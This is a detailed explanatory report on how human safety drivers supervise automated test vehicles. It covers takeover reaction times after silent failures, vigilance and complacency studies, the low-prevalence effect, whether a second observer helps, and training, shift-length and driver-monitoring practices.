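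In a 2025 experiment led by Camila Correa-Julian at UCLA, 72 people supervised a simulated Level 3 car. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* reports that drivers who received a timely warning had a 6 percent probability of collision, compared with up to 52 percent for those who received none. Heavy traffic often outweighed the benefit of a warning. The 52 percent figure should not be applied directly to safety drivers, who know they must watch for unannounced failures. But the results suggest that success after an alert is a poor predictor of performance in a silent failure.

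### Taking over after a silent failure

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) examined steering errors in a driving simulator. The car followed a bend under automation, then began to drift towards the edge of the road without warning. Participants had to notice the drift, pull a paddle behind the steering wheel to take control and steer back. The researchers varied how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted.

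People reacted more slowly to gradual drifts but still had more time left when they took over. The researchers' fitted results put the average reaction time at about 1.6 seconds for a drift that would reach the edge in three seconds, leaving 1.4 seconds. With six seconds available, the reaction took about 3.5 seconds and left 2.5. A test driver may therefore be slow to respond to a subtle drift even while watching the road.

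In some trials, participants also had to listen for particular letters and count them. This reduced the time left at takeover by about 0.1 seconds and made their steering responses about 12 percent smaller. Listening to a co-driver's routine calls may have a similar effect, though useful information about the road could more than make up for it. Participants left the road in only 0.25 percent of trials, but they knew to watch for drift because every trial contained a steering error, though some were negligible. The simulator study in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated* (2026) also included a silent failure in every automated trial, with the car heading towards a motorcycle. Safety drivers rarely know that a failure is coming in the next few seconds.

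Some responses are also dangerously slower than the average. Mole and colleagues expected most of the variation in future responses to come from differences between responses by the same person, rather than differences between people. A driver who usually reacts in one second may occasionally take three, and at 35 mph the car would travel 47 m before that driver touched the brake. Choosing people with fast average reactions can't remove this risk, so a programme should assess drivers' responses to repeated, unexpected failures, paying close attention to the slowest.

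### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it

Fast reactions don't help a driver who expects the car to deal with the hazard. In 2018, researchers at Volvo Cars reported test-track experiments with 106 of the company's employees, none of them test drivers. Each participant's car followed another at 70 km/h under highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around a stationary inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the participant about three seconds to act.

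In the two experiments where the automation did not avoid the obstacle, 21 of 76 drivers hit it while looking at it. The researchers had told all 76 to supervise and intervene, and the car reminded them if they looked away. Sixty had also received training, most of them in a classroom, that covered the car's inability to detect objects on the road. Many of those who crashed said they had trusted the car or realised too late that it would not respond. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this."

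At 70 km/h, a car travels about 58 m in three seconds and needs about 56 m to stop, assuming a 1.5-second reaction and 7 m/s² braking. A driver who took another fifth of a second to react would have had to steer around the obstacle. Of the 30 drivers reminded to hold the wheel, 9 still crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who were not reminded. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that holding the wheel made crashes more likely.

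These results apply only in part to safety drivers. A company tells its test drivers that the prototype will fail, and they should have practised more than participants who received a short lesson. The participants were also on a closed track with a backup safety driver, and a few said that hitting the target would probably have been harmless. But a mature prototype can perform well for weeks, and half an hour of good performance was enough for some participants to expect the car to avoid the obstacle. The experiments show why checking where drivers are looking, or whether they are holding the wheel, can't establish that they will intervene.

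A late callout could help here. A driver who is already looking at the obstacle with hands on the wheel only needs to decide, and hearing "disengage" might end their hesitation. If the co-driver speaks as soon as the obstacle appears, a 1.2-second callout and a 0.8-second reaction leave one second for steering. The Volvo experiments had no co-driver to warn the participant, so this possible benefit remains untested.

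### Mistakes during and after the takeover

Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis combined the results of 51 studies and found that faster takeovers went with harsher acceleration and more movement within the lane, according to NRSO, a Greek road safety observatory. Hurrying may not be the cause, because an urgent situation demands both a faster response and a harder manoeuvre. In the drift experiment by Mole and colleagues, drivers steered about 80 percent more when they had half as much time left at takeover. At motorway speed, that much steering could send a truck into the next lane.

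A driver may also misjudge the steering because it feels different from when they last drove manually. Popular Science's *New study* describes an experiment in which people needed practice to adapt to more sensitive steering, even when they knew about the change. Those participants didn't veer off course, but a safety driver who last steered by hand in a depot and then takes over at 65 mph could face a similar adjustment with less room for error. Regular manual driving at test speeds may help.

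Pressing the wrong pedal is another risk. The Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* describes research in which more than three-quarters of drivers accelerated and steered after a failure instead of braking. One-third of those drivers later thought they had braked. Accelerating can be the right response if another vehicle is about to hit the car from behind, but a driver who believes they are braking can't make that choice. Repeated practice from the ready posture is more useful than telling drivers which pedal to press.

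Drivers can also be wrong about whether they or the automation are in control. Some Level 2 cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off, while in others doing so disengages it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that most drivers believed their own car allowed shared steering, whether or not it did. The accelerator can also cause confusion, since it may override some systems only temporarily. A test programme should make these controls work the same way in every vehicle a driver uses. The mode callout described earlier can also help the co-driver catch a mistake.

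Taking over can be dangerous when the car is already responding correctly. In simulator research, between 15.7 and 25.5 percent of drivers intervened while an automated car was braking hard for a vehicle that had cut in, and some interventions led to collisions. A driver who releases the brake to steer could undo a stop that would have worked. Precautionary takeovers avoid part of this problem because they happen before the car begins an emergency manoeuvre. Once it has begun one, the driver has to judge whether a different response would be safer, which is much harder than following a rule to take over when in doubt.

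Safety drivers also need to practise overriding false emergency braking, when the car brakes for something that isn't there. In a simulator study with 32 people, 25 failed to override it by pressing the accelerator. Braking harder or just holding the wheel leaves the car at risk of being hit from behind.

A driver can also hand control back to the ADS too early. The object that caused the fault may still be beside the car, and the system may repeat the mistake if it is re-engaged there. The driver should first pass the hazard, settle the speed and lane position, and check that traffic behind has adjusted. If the driver can't tell why the takeover was necessary, they should stay in manual control until the crew can park and discuss it.

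After a takeover, a driver may need longer to regain full attention than to correct the car's position. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds after a takeover to return to their normal pattern of watching the road. A safety driver who was already watching may need less time, but at 35 mph a car travels about 230 m in 15 seconds, far enough to reach another junction before the driver is ready to supervise again.

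## How well people monitor automation, alone and in pairs

A driver can react quickly only to a fault that somebody has noticed, and experiments on monitoring give good reason to worry that a person watching alone will miss faults. In several experiments, pairs did no better than individuals, even though a second person should help a great deal, because a fault goes undetected only if both people miss it.

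### Attention during a single watch

The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying vigilance in the 1940s because radar operators were having problems. In his clock test, a pointer moved around a blank dial in regular steps, and the observer had to report an occasional double step. Observers detected fewer double steps as the watch went on. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of vigilance in partially automated cars, reports that performance on such tasks falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off for the next 30 to 90. If that pattern holds in a test car, a driver who hands over after an hour has spent about 45 minutes at the lower level.

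Researchers disagree about the cause. McWilliams and Ward emphasize underload, in which a task demands so little that people's attention drifts. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) found signs of underload in brain activity recorded during a test-track experiment. The rival explanation is that watching for rare events is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention. In a 40-minute simulated drive, people monitoring a partially automated car detected fewer hazards as time passed. They did worse when the researchers made the monitoring more demanding, and they reported high workload and stress. That fits the accounts of the Chinese safety drivers, most of whom found supervising harder than driving.

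Each explanation may be right for a different kind of road. McWilliams and Ward write mainly about monotonous highways, where Waymo's small in-car tasks make the most sense, whereas a city street gives a driver much more to check.

Most of this research covers periods much shorter than a working day. McWilliams and Ward list 20 papers, with samples of 10 to 184 people. Only two of the papers used real roads, and the longest drive lasted an hour. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (2025), which comes closer to a safety driver's job, compared how eight shuttle operators watched complex stretches of road in the first and last hours of a shift. The operators were generally alert enough, but they failed to look left in 21 percent of the situations that called for it, right in 38 percent, and behind in 58 percent. Ordinary bus drivers may also skip some of these looks, so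 automation isn't necessarily the cause of every missed look.

People are also poor judges of their own readiness. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, yet overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. A supervisor who asks a safety driver whether they feel alert will therefore learn little about how well the driver would notice hazards.

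### Complacency towards a steady system

Complacency may depend on how steadily the automation performs, as well as on how rarely it fails.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 adults on a simplified flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. The participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. They knew that the computer would miss some malfunctions and that they had to catch those themselves. For some participants, the computer corrected the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute period, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For the others, the number switched between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

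The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later period, the people with the variable computer caught more of the malfunctions it missed, and after 40 minutes they were catching over 80 percent. The detection rate of the people with the constant computer stayed low, whether the computer missed two malfunctions per period or seven. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. The constant group improved but still didn't catch up.

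Within this range, steady performance seems to have reduced people's watchfulness more than high reliability did. But the groups were small, and even the better computer failed about once every five minutes, far more often than a mature test car does. A test programme could imitate the variable condition by moving drivers between mature and experimental software releases, although nobody in these studies tried that.

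Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, made the same comparison with 40 people across two experiments, and the constant group did substantially worse after about 20 minutes. They also found that when watching the gauges was people's only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the computer's reliability. This supports Uber's later rule that the person behind the wheel should do nothing except supervise. It also suggests that a lone driver who logs events, or a co-driver with a laptop, may miss more failures. Removing other tasks doesn't always prevent lapses, though, since Mackworth's observers had only one task and their detection still declined.

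People can be complacent about a machine, checking it too little, even when they underestimate its reliability. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a similar task either with or without a computer that announced events. The computer failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the computer missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. (Skitka also gives the first group's accuracy on these events as 65 percent, which would mean about 2.1 misses, but the gap is large either way.) Yet the students with the computer guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94.

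The students with the computer still responded correctly to more of the 100 events, 88.7 compared with 83.7 for those without it. Automation can improve the overall result even while it makes people worse at catching the errors that remain.

### Why people miss rare failures

People miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed five online experiments with 16 to 32 licensed drivers each. The drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. In most of the experiments, half of the clips contained a hazard in one session and 4 percent did in the other. The miss rate about doubled when hazards were rare. It also at least doubled for the quarter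 of hazards that other drivers had rated the most dangerous. In one experiment, telling half of the participants about the effect beforehand made no difference.

*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two possible explanations. People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, or they may demand stronger evidence before deciding that something is a hazard. Song and Wolfe's results mostly support the second explanation.

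Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, shows why demanding more evidence can be reasonable. Let π be the share of scenes that contain a hazard. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the scene would be to look as it does if there were a hazard than if there were none. To keep the average cost of mistakes as low as possible, an observer should report a hazard only when

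strength of evidence > ((1 − π) ÷ π) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half of the scenes contain a hazard and 24 when only 4 percent do. So a person who wants to be right as often as possible should let some real hazards pass.

For a safety driver, missing a failure is far worse than taking over needlessly, so the threshold for taking over should stay low even when failures are very rare. A company that criticises drivers for unnecessary takeovers makes false alarms seem worse to them, which raises the threshold. A high threshold may also help explain why some participants in Volvo's experiments watched the obstacle until they hit it.

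A safety driver normally gets much longer than a third of a second to judge a scene, so the miss rates themselves don't apply to a test car. But a mature system fails in far fewer than 4 percent of scenes, and the effect tends to grow as targets become rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent.

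Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce how often people miss rare targets in visual searches. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them. People also raised more false alarms afterwards, which a test programme could tolerate better than a hospital. The closest equivalent for a safety driver would be a simulator session with frequent staged failures before a shift.

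### Whether complacency is the person's fault

In *Death By Uber 4*, an essay on the Tempe crash, Green objects to the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the person's mind. He argues that people who stop checking a system after dozens of uneventful trips are responding normally to circumstances the company created. He thinks no one could watch the same monotonous road with full attention for more than 70 circuits. *Perspectives on Human Error* argues more generally that stories about individual blunders hide the conditions that led to them.

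There is good evidence that complacency isn't confined to careless people. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

Not everyone lapses, though Green treats a lapse as inevitable. In another of Skitka's experiments, about half of the participants missed none of the six events that the computer failed to announce, and the other 51 percent missed between three and four on average. In the experiment with 80 students, those who felt that the computer let them off-load responsibility also tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44), which suggests that people's attention depends partly on what they think their job is.

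A company can be confident that some of its drivers will lapse, even if it can't tell which ones. That makes the company mainly responsible for preventing lapses, since it can change the task and the drivers can't. How much blame a driver deserves for a particular lapse also depends on what the driver was doing and what the company had told them.

In its policy statement *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Vehicles (2.0)* (2022), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society asks manufacturers to teach safety drivers how to stay vigilant and to give them supporting displays and monitoring systems. Of these measures, teaching has the weakest evidence. When Skitka explicitly warned people that they might overlook events the computer didn't announce, they overlooked just as many.

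### Experiments with a second person

Skitka gave that warning in a report on an experiment that also tested whether a partner helps. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and communication. These pairs were quite similar to a driver and a co-driver with a laptop, because the co-pilot had a competing task and could respond to an event only by telling the pilot.

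*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people monitoring automation alone and in pairs. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and having a partner made no significant difference. If one person misses 31 percent of events, two equally good monitors whose misses are unrelated should both miss only about 0.6 of the six. With 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large, but a small one could easily have gone undetected.

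The students also made commission errors, following a wrong instruction from the computer even though the gauges contradicted it. Having a partner didn't reduce these errors either, but the warning did, from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. The result for unannounced events is the relevant one for silent failures, because they give the driver no instruction to follow.

*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001), a companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center, tested crews of two pilots. The pilots made the same kinds of errors, so professional experience didn't remove the problem. But as Skitka points out, the study didn't test pilots working alone, so it can't show how much the second pilot contributed. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and having two people search together was among those that failed.

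None of these experiments shows why the second person added so little. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), looked for social loafing, the tendency of people to put less effort into a task they share. They gave 36 people, nearly all students, three simulated jobs in a chemical plant. One job was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Half did all three jobs alone. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count. The partners actually worked separately, behind partitions and without talking, and the researchers combined their records afterwards.

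There were 144 diagnoses in 48 minutes. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of them (78 percent), while people with a partner each checked only 85 (59 percent). In each pair, 125 (87 percent) were checked by at least one member.

If each partner had checked as much as the people working alone, and their omissions were unrelated, only about 5 percent of the diagnoses would have gone unchecked by both. If each had skipped 41 percent at random, the figure would have been 17 percent. The actual figure was slightly below 17 percent, so partners did not tend to skip the same diagnoses. The pairs lost most of their potential advantage because each person checked less than people working alone.

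The pairs left about 40 percent fewer diagnoses unchecked than people working alone, but nine pairs are too few to tell whether that was luck. Cymek and colleagues read a little too much into this small experiment when they conclude that teams were not considerably better than individuals because the difference between 125 and 112 wasn't statistically significant. It is more worrying that the pairs' clear lead in the first eight minutes or so mostly disappeared as people working alone improved with practice. The automation also never failed during the experiment, so the figures measure how often people checked, not how many faults they caught.

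*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) included failures and varied how partners expected their performance to be assessed. Partners who thought that only the team's performance would count found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the team as a whole did no better than one person. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and the team did better than one person. This is the most useful of these results for a test programme because individual feedback is inexpensive to provide.

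People can also loaf when their partner is a machine. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for defects, some after being told they were working with a robot. Those who shared the work found fewer defects within about 90 minutes than the others. Onnasch, one of the researchers, told Robohub in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* that she would expect a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. A co-driver, a driver monitoring system and a car that rarely needs help could each give a safety driver on such a shift a reason to relax.

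### Where a second person does help

Double-checking has a better record where two people examine the same thing separately. Some breast-screening programmes have two readers examine each woman's images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested an alternative, which was to add images known to contain a tumour so that readers would see tumours more often. Readers did not find more cancers this way than with double reading. However, they have more time than a car crew, and either reader can flag a possible cancer without the other's help.

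A co-driver's warning is similar to a passenger pointing out a cyclist or an alarm sounding. Drivers respond best to such cues when they expect them to be right and to matter. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people responded to a well-timed warning in 0.28 seconds on average when every clip contained a hazard, and in 1.67 seconds when only half did. These figures come from two separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. If the difference is real, a driver who hears an urgent callout once in several months may be slow to act on it.

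A partner may also keep the driver awake. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), a test-track study of whether talking to an AI agent reduces fatigue, the researchers told participants not to chat with the safety driver because this could have affected the results. Staying awake would help on an empty motorway, but it wouldn't correct a driver who is looking the wrong way.

### The arithmetic of a joint miss

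If the driver misses a share p₁ of faults, the co-driver misses a share p₂, and their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is p₁ × p₂. If each misses 10 percent, together they miss 1 percent, one-tenth of what either would miss alone.

If the same faults tend to catch both people out, the share is higher:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. The formula follows from scoring each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both people miss, so its average is the share of cases that both miss. By the definition of correlation, this average exceeds p₁p₂ by ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation for a person with miss rate p is √(p(1 − p)).

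If each person misses 10 percent of faults and the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.5, both people miss 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 percent of faults. Adding the second person then cuts undetected faults by less than half, compared with 90 percent if their misses were independent, although each person is equally attentive in both cases.

Two people's misses can be strongly correlated even if neither influences the other. Suppose nine faults in ten are easy to see and each person misses 1 percent of them, while the tenth is nearly invisible and each person misses 91 percent of that kind. Each person then misses 10 percent of faults overall, but both miss the same 8.3 percent, because nearly all their misses are of the invisible kind. The correlation between their misses is about 0.8. In *Errors in visual search*, people missed clearly visible targets almost at random but tended to miss the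 same hard-to-see targets repeatedly, which suggests that this is a realistic concern. A second person should therefore be most useful for faults that anyone could see with a moment's attention, and least useful for a dark object on an unlit road.

The formula counts detections, but most co-drivers can't brake. If the driver corrects every fault they notice, and acts in time on a share r of the co-driver's warnings about the others, then

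faults not corrected = p₁ − r × (p₁ − both miss)

All the inputs to the table are illustrative, including the assumption that half of the warnings succeed (r = 0.5). The co-driver with a laptop watches the road 40 percent of the time and catches 90 percent of the faults that occur then, for an overall miss rate of 64 percent. The relaxed driver misses twice as many faults as usual because somebody else is watching.

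| Crew | Driver misses | Co-driver misses | Correlation | Both miss | Not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 10% | – | – | – | 10% |
| Two attentive people, unrelated misses | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1% | 5.5% |
| Two attentive people, related misses | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| Co-driver busy with a laptop | 10% | 64% | 0 | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| Relaxed driver, attentive co-driver | 20% | 10% | 0 | 2% | 11% |
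| Relaxed driver, co-driver with a laptop | 20% | 64% | 0 | 12.8% | 16.4% |

A relaxed driver and an attentive co-driver both miss only 2 percent of events, compared with 10 percent for a lone driver. Yet this crew is slightly more dangerous than the lone driver, because half of the co-driver's warnings are ineffective. When the co-driver has a laptop, the crew becomes worse than a lone driver once the driver's own miss rate rises from 10 percent to just over 12 percent.

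The same arithmetic roughly reproduces Cymek's 2018 result. Suppose a person working alone catches 90 percent of failures, and each member of a pair catches 25 percent fewer, or 67.5 percent. Each member then misses 32.5 percent. If their misses are unrelated, the pair would miss 10.6 percent of failures, about the same as the 10 percent missed by one person working alone.

The hypothetical co-driver in the earlier example noticed half of the faults that the driver missed. That co-driver might be inattentive and miss half of all faults, whether or not the driver notices them. Or the co-driver might be attentive and miss only 10 percent, but tend to miss the same faults as the driver, with a correlation of 0.44. A company that knows only the crew's combined record can't tell which is true, though the inattentive co-driver needs fewer distractions and the attentive one needs a different view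 or different expectations.

### Keeping two observers independent

The driver's own attention matters most, so the company should tell drivers to supervise as if they were alone. Telling them probably won't be enough, so it should also check whether they do. Cymek's results suggest recording what each person notices and giving them individual feedback. For example, the driver and co-driver could each press a button when they see a hazard, before either speaks. If the company only reviews whether the crew as a whole avoided trouble, it recreates the conditions under which participants working in pairs found fewer failures in Cymek's study.

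A co-driver looking at a laptop isn't a second observer, so closing the laptop on difficult stretches would improve the figures in the table more than any change in how the pair talk to each other.

Callouts can make the driver and co-driver more likely to miss the same things. A driver who hears "clear" may stop looking and so miss whatever the co-driver missed. Co-drivers should therefore report what they see and avoid announcing that nothing is there. The driver also shouldn't wait for the co-driver's opinion before forming their own.

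Two people will miss different things if they look from different positions, start their scan on different sides, or expect different kinds of failure. A software technician and a professional driver may be a good pair for this reason. But if each watches only one side of the road, neither can catch what the other misses, so their areas need to overlap where a miss would be most serious. Two people who start a shift together will also tire together, which is a reason to relieve them at different times.

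A simulator test comparing crews with lone drivers could also measure the correlation between two people's misses, if it recorded which failures each person noticed. The company needs to know whether drivers catch fewer failures when a partner is present before it counts the partner as a safety measure.

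## Selection, training, working hours and supervision

Staging failures is the surest way to find out which ones a driver catches, and it is safest to do this before the driver supervises a prototype in traffic. In 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommended staging failures after basic driving lessons and before any work on public roads. Daimler, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber's self-driving unit contributed to the recommendation.

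### From applicant to safety driver

An applicant should have at least three years' experience as a licensed driver, a valid licence for the type of vehicle under test, and no serious moving violation, such as drink-driving or street racing, in the previous three years. The company also gives applicants a driving assessment and a drug test, and rejects those with a felony conviction in those three years. These checks keep out people with a record of taking risks, but they are poor tests of whether someone can pay attention to a car that rarely goes wrong.

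The consortium uses interviews and questionnaires about "mindset" to try to find people who are interested in new technology but expect it to fail. It offers no evidence that an interview can identify them, and an applicant can easily guess the right answers.

Trainees first learn manual driving, in a classroom and then on a closed course. They practise evasive manoeuvres and keeping control afterwards, because the car may already be badly placed when a driver takes over late. They then drive manually in and around the operational design domain (ODD) to learn how local traffic behaves before they judge how the software handles it. They must pass a written exam and a driving test to continue.

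The next lessons cover the automated driving system (ADS), including each sensor's strengths and weaknesses and how to tell whether the system is engaged. They are meant to give drivers the right amount of trust in the system. For example, a driver who knows that the radar often misses low objects has a reason to brake early for one.

Back on the closed course, actors perform scripted movements in front of the car in situations where the trainers know what the system will do, so that trainees learn what normal behaviour looks like from the driver's seat. In fault injection, the trainers then introduce a failure, or a situation the ADS can't handle, and the trainee has to intervene. Trainees also practise with the system running in a degraded state.

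In Volvo's experiments, some drivers who had learned that the car could not detect objects still waited for it to avoid one. Fault injection addresses this weakness of classroom teaching, but trainees in a fault-injection session know that a fault is coming. The consortium also recommends random attention tests, which a company could combine with fault injection by hiding a single fault in an hour of uneventful driving. Simulators can stage faults that would be too dangerous on a track. The consortium says nobody should ever inject faults on a public road.

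In the last stage, the trainee supervises the car on public roads with an experienced person on board, sometimes after a period as co-driver or observer. Qualified drivers are then periodically re-evaluated on their driving and their knowledge of the current hardware and software. Refresher courses include fault injection again, because a driver may otherwise go months without practising an emergency takeover. Drivers whose performance slips, or who return after a long absence, may have to repeat part or all of the training.

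The consortium sets no interval for re-evaluating drivers, but it wants companies to review the training at least once a year, using Kirkpatrick's four levels. The most informative result would be the share of staged faults that safety drivers catch, measured again some months after the course.

### A two-day course for bus drivers

A British trial used a much shorter course. *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) reports interviews with the trainer and all six safety drivers of an automated minibus that carried passengers in Oxfordshire in 2023. The operator, First Bus, advertised the role on a depot noticeboard and chose among applicants by their experience, collisions and complaints from the public. It also wanted people with a positive attitude to the trial, whereas the American consortium wanted some scepticism.

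The course took less than two days. The six drivers shared two or three hours on a track, spent a morning in the classroom, and then shared four hours on the route. If they divided the time equally, each had 20 to 30 minutes on the track and 40 minutes on the route. They took no formal test, but each had to complete at least two loops of the route, and the trainer could have stopped anyone who gave cause for concern. He put the track session before the classroom because he thought the lesson would mean more to people who had already felt the bus drive itself.

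The drivers were happy with the course, and the bus ran on two short routes for 12 weeks without a safety incident or near miss. That is too little driving to show that the course was sufficient. All six drivers had at least four years' experience driving buses, which probably made up for some of the missing training. Flower and colleagues suggest more rigorous selection and training for people without that background.

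One safety driver said that when his autonomous bus mounted the kerb at a roundabout, he did not take control immediately because it "usually corrects itself". He had seen the bus pass close to kerbs many times without harm, so his trust was understandable, but it delayed his response to a real error. Several sessions of fault injection might have taught him to treat the same movement as a warning.

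### The working day

The consortium recommends a briefing at least once a day, and before every trip if the software or the assignment changes that often. A manager tells the crew what has changed since their last drive and goes through the system's known limits, the route, the weather and what to do after a crash. Before the briefing, the support team should confirm that the new software has passed its tests and that the crew are rested and free of medicines that could affect them.

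The company should also agree on the software's known limits before it designs the route. If the latest version has trouble with roundabouts, for example, the planners can avoid them or warn the crew about each one.

The crew next walks round the vehicle and uses a checklist to inspect the tyres, windscreen, lights, batteries and sensors. A dirty or loose sensor could cause errors that the briefing did not cover. If the crew, vehicle or trip changes later in the day, the crew repeats the routine, so a co-driver who joins after lunch should also be briefed on the software.

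Software changes during the drive would make the briefing out of date. SAE International's road-testing guidance, J3018, therefore allows engineers to tune the software during a test only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable.

In the debriefing after the drive, the crew also tells the engineers whether the drive met the aims of the test, and any limits the crew found go onto the list for the next shift's briefing. The drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed often did not get this kind of feedback, and people are likely to report less if they never hear what happened to their reports.

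### Limits on time at the wheel

*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes internal fatigue, which comes mostly from poor sleep, from task-related fatigue, which comes from the work itself. Even a well-rested driver can develop task-related fatigue, and the two kinds add up. Limits on daily hours mainly help with internal fatigue, while breaks during a shift help with task-related fatigue.

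The consortium leaves the maximum daily hours to each company because there is little research on safety drivers. It suggests borrowing from other American transport rules, which limit pilots to 8 or 9 hours of flying, drivers carrying passengers to 10 hours, truck drivers to 11, and train crews to 12 hours of work. Those limits apply to people who are mostly busy, so they may be too generous for someone who only watches.

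The consortium's baseline is a 15-minute break after every two hours of ADS operation, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads, the maturity of the system and how much rest the driver has had. A driver following it could spend seven and a quarter hours of an eight-hour shift supervising. In laboratory vigilance tasks, most of the decline in attention comes in the first 15 minutes, so two hours looks like a compromise between keeping drivers attentive and limiting interruptions to testing.

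Some of Waymo's early data also support shorter spells. In 2012 and 2013, Google let employees who had not worked on the system supervise an early version on freeways after two hours' training. Cameras recorded incautious behaviour in 66 percent of sessions longer than 30 minutes, but in only 11 percent of those under 15 minutes. Some people fell asleep, although they knew the company was monitoring them, and by the end every participant had shown clear inattention.

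Part of that difference would appear even if attention stayed constant, because a longer session gives more time for a lapse. If a ten-minute session has an 11 percent chance of containing a lapse, a 40-minute session has a chance of 1 − 0.89⁴, or about 37 percent. Constant attention would therefore explain the 66 percent figure only if the long sessions lasted much longer than 40 minutes. The participants were ordinary employees, not trained safety drivers, so the figures are better evidence that long sessions are risky than of where the limit should be.

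The table compares the arrangements. The row for China comes from the interviews by Chu and colleagues, and Argo AI's rules come from the company's description of its testing, which Deadline Detroit reprinted.

| Programme | Time before a break or swap | Other arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, 2019 | Two hours, then a 15-minute break | Each company sets a daily maximum |
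| Argo AI, 2019 | Two hours at most | Extra breaks and seat swaps at any time; a day without driving on request |
| Companies in China, 2022 | Usually one hour at most | Unspecified |
| Waymo's framework, 2022 | No fixed interval | Extra breaks when a survey, a camera or a missed task suggests fatigue |
| Oxfordshire minibus, 2023 | One or two hours, then a swap | Shift from 7:00 to 18:30 with two half-hour breaks |

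Swapping seats gives the driver a change of task while the car stays in use. It only works if both people are qualified to drive, and the person who moves to the passenger seat isn't resting if they have to log events or watch the road. The Oxfordshire drivers were on the bus for eleven and a half hours, so an hour away from the wheel may have done little to reduce internal fatigue.

Argo AI also gave its drivers a new partner every day, because it did not want familiarity to "take off their edge". The airline accidents that happened on the pilots' first day together are some reason to be cautious about changing partners this often. But Waymo found that drivers were reluctant to report a tired colleague they had grown close to. Rotating partners within a small group that has trained together would partly avoid both problems.

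Favaro and colleagues also recommend moving shifts later when the hours have to change, because this disturbs sleep less than moving them earlier. A shift that must start four hours later would move by two hours on each of two days. New drivers should begin with a partner and work alone only after an assessment, and a driver who has frequent or severe episodes of fatigue should be assessed again before working alone.

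### How a driver monitoring system works

A driver monitoring system usually has a camera facing the driver and an infrared light so it can work at night. Software finds the face in each image, locates points such as the corners of the eyes and jaw, and uses their positions to calculate which way the head is turned. More advanced systems also follow the eyes and measure how long the eyelids stay closed.

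If the driver's eyes close or turn away from the road for too long, the system alerts the driver, for example with a tone, a vibrating seat and a flashing light. In Waymo's framework, it may also send live video to people elsewhere, who rate the driver's drowsiness on a five-level scale. Rubbing the face or eyes suggests moderate drowsiness, closing the eyes for two seconds or more suggests the driver is very drowsy, and closing them for over four seconds is rated at the highest level.

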